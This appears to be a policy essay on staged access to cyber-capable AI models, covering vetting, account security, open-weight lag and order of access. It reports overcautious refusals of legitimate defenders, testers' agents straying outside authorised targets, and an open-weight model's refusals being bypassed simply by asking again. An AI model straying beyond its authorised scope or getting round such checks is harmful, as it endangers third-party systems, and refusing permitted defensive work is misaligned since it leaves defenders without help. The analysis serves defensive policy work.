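Sending flagged requests to a weaker model also offers limited protection, because the weaker model may still be capable enough to carry them out. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were capable enough for the agent in RAND's retest, and Fable 5.2 falls back on Opus 4.8, a later version of Opus. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so a flagged request may still fail. But when the target is weakly defended, the protection probably comes from those safeguards rather than from the model's lack of ability.

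### If experts gain most

Skill is a poor reason to trust an applicant if AI helps experts most. Approving only experts would then select the people who could do the most damage, although it could keep the risk low if experts gained little. This is a real concern because experienced testers made large gains with AI in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

Anthropic asks for evidence of competence, among other things. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access can offer security certifications, conference talks or a redacted report from an earlier test. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company within three hours. The newsletter infers that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation. A criminal can pass a certification exam, but a public career is a little more reassuring because it takes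 years to fake and gives its owner something to lose.

Other checks are closer to a test of purpose. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access, and it wants in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But the applicant supplies that confirmation. A stronger check would tie access to particular targets. Anthropic already makes applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider run a command to prove that they control the account, and it could ask for similar proof that a tester's client controls the network to be attacked. This wouldn't work for all security research. For example, a researcher can look for flaws in open-source software on a private copy without anyone's permission.

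OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help with the problem Yu and colleagues found, in which legitimate testers' agents strayed outside their authorised targets, but it doesn't help when the user sets a criminal scope.

### If skill no longer matters

If an agent can work without expert guidance, a stolen login to it is almost as useful to a beginner as to a professional. Developers then have to consider who could get hold of an approved account, as well as who applied for it.

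Both companies have tightened account security. Anthropic requires Defense Access users who connect through its programming interface to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a thief can use a stolen key for a week at most. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier from 15 December 2026. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since 1 September. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but lose their special access, and that individuals must also pass a government ID check.

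Limits on the number of users matter for the same reason. Suppose each of 75 approved people has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing control of their account in a given year. Their organisation then has about a 7% chance of losing at least one account that year, and a programme with 100 such organisations would lose seven or eight accounts a year on average. Giving more defenders access raises that number even if they are all honest.

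This problem may already have occurred. According to the headline of a story linked by VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. If that is right, vetting the approved users wasn't enough to keep others out.

### Defenders without security staff

A dental practice or a small charity is a novice at defending itself. It might gain more from a capable model than a bank that already employs a security team, but it has nobody who could describe its security work on an application for access. RAND's and Meta's trials tested attacking, so they don't show how much a small organisation would gain in defence. Such an organisation may also struggle to use the model's help, since defenders often can't tell whether a change has improved their security.

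Anthropic's entry requirements for Defense Access aren't very high. Individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, can apply on an ordinary paid plan, and the company aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is harder to get because it is open only to organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks, but high demand has made it take longer. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and proof of recent work.

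An organisation with no security staff is probably better served by a provider that uses the model on its behalf. Anthropic approves some security firms to do this as a "managed service", in which the firm's staff run the model and check the results, and the customer receives only the finished work. The customer needs no expertise and can't misuse the model because it has no access to it. The provider still has to verify that the customer owns the systems being tested, or a criminal could order a list of someone else's weaknesses. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* likewise directs organisations to their existing security providers.

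OpenAI is also subsidising access for some defenders. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, announced a $1 billion commitment that covers this access, training and technical support. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says the subsidised access will run for six months. State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. Ordinary small companies aren't on that list, although they are the victims in the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a separate discount for American public bodies, under which they pay no licence fee and half price for usage.

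Open-source maintainers may need help with repairs more than they need access. In a project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, AI and expert reviewers have examined 65 open-source projects. They raised 1,885 possible issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. That is about four possible issues for every accepted patch, though some issues will turn out to be harmless and one patch can fix several. Human work was also the bottleneck in Demirer and colleagues' data on ordinary software.

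### Refused defenders and misuse by approved users

Vetting and safeguards both block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows.

In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the company's earlier model for approved specialists, completed only 57.3%. If everyone with access had been using it legitimately, the other 42.7% would have been wrong refusals. But these were test prompts, so the figure may not match how often real defenders had trouble. VKTR reports that the safeguards on Fable 5, which is available to the public, took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Attackers are presumably a tiny share of Fable's users, so most of those interrupted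 sessions were probably legitimate.

Wrongly rejected applications are harder to count. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check and then being told that OpenAI couldn't verify them. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. The researcher suspected a bug and said OpenAI's support staff had no way to escalate the case. One complaint isn't evidence of how common this is, but it shows that the two companies can reach different decisions about the same person.

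Even accurate vetting can turn away many defenders for each criminal it stops, because most applicants are honest. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them criminals, and the developer rejects 90% of the criminals and 10% of the defenders. It stops nine criminals and refuses 99 defenders, or 11 for each criminal stopped. If only one applicant in 1,000 is a criminal, the same vetting refuses about 111 defenders for each criminal stopped. Vetting could still be worthwhile if each criminal would otherwise do enormous damage, which is more likely if AI helps experts most.

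Neither Anthropic's programme rules nor OpenAI's August announcement gives the number of applicants, rejections, successful second applications or users removed for misuse. Publishing those four figures for each tier would let outsiders judge whether the vetting is too strict or too loose, without revealing any attack methods. At present, that judgment depends on guesses like the ones above.

### How long open-weight models leave

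Staged access delays wider access only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October. These estimates are too close together to show whether the lag changed between July and October.

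CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with AISI to evaluate Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. It found Kimi K3 well below the leading closed models but above GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June (CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

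CAISI doesn't convert this into months, but earlier results on the same network allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged about 16 steps with the same budget. In April, Mythos Preview became the first closed model to finish the network.

| Comparison | Approximate lag |
|---|---|
| AISI: GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
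| Epoch AI's October estimate | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, by average progress on The Last Ones | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, by first completion of The Last Ones | 3 months |

The last two rows are the least reliable because they come from one network and one model. The two rows differ because a model can succeed once long before it succeeds regularly. A defender who could be ruined by a single break-in should worry about the shorter figure. Kimi K3 was further behind on writing exploits. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

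Safeguards on these open-weight models did little to stop attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the work in the joint evaluation. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again, which takes no expertise. Price isn't much of a barrier either. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek model.

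How much time defenders gain from the lag between restricted and open-weight models depends on how soon they get access and how long their repairs take. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind. A software company that gets access on the first day and needs three months for repairs finishes with three months to spare. A hospital that waits two months for access and needs five for repairs finishes a month late. If the lag is four months, the software company has one month to spare and the hospital is three months late. Slow approval therefore does the most harm to organisations that are also slow to make repairs.

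### The case against staging, and an order of access

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is practical, since an unrestricted one would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review code. He objects that the benefits go to companies that can afford the compliance work. The open-source projects those companies depend on have no budget for it, and their maintainers will face automated attacks once equivalent models spread.

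He is right about the most advanced access. An independent maintainer can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and GPT-6 Cyber went to a handful of customers first. But maintainers can get Defense Access, which covers checking whether a reported flaw is real, and OpenAI's subsidies include them. The big companies' earlier access can also help everyone else, because a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it.

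Organisations that don't install a published repair may end up worse off, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison easier. If giving approved users early access produces hundreds of repairs at once, it could overwhelm a small organisation that installs updates by hand. Developers should therefore judge staged access by how many vulnerable systems people have updated rather than by how many flaws approved users have found.

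OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for granting access in stages because we are in a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. The window is short, so the order of access matters a great deal. The makers and maintainers of widely used software should come first, including those with no money, because their fixes reach people who will never apply for access themselves. Providers that serve many small organisations should come next, ahead of companies that would use the model only on their own networks. Independent researchers and hobbyists could wait longer for exploit-writing tools, provided they can already get defensive ones.

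The restrictions on each model should also be temporary. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, a determined attacker can use it instead, so refusing defenders the closed model achieves much less. Safeguards on the closed model may still stop some beginners, who find a commercial product easier to set up than a downloaded model. Developers could therefore keep the safeguards on the public version but lift them for almost any identifiable defender who asks.
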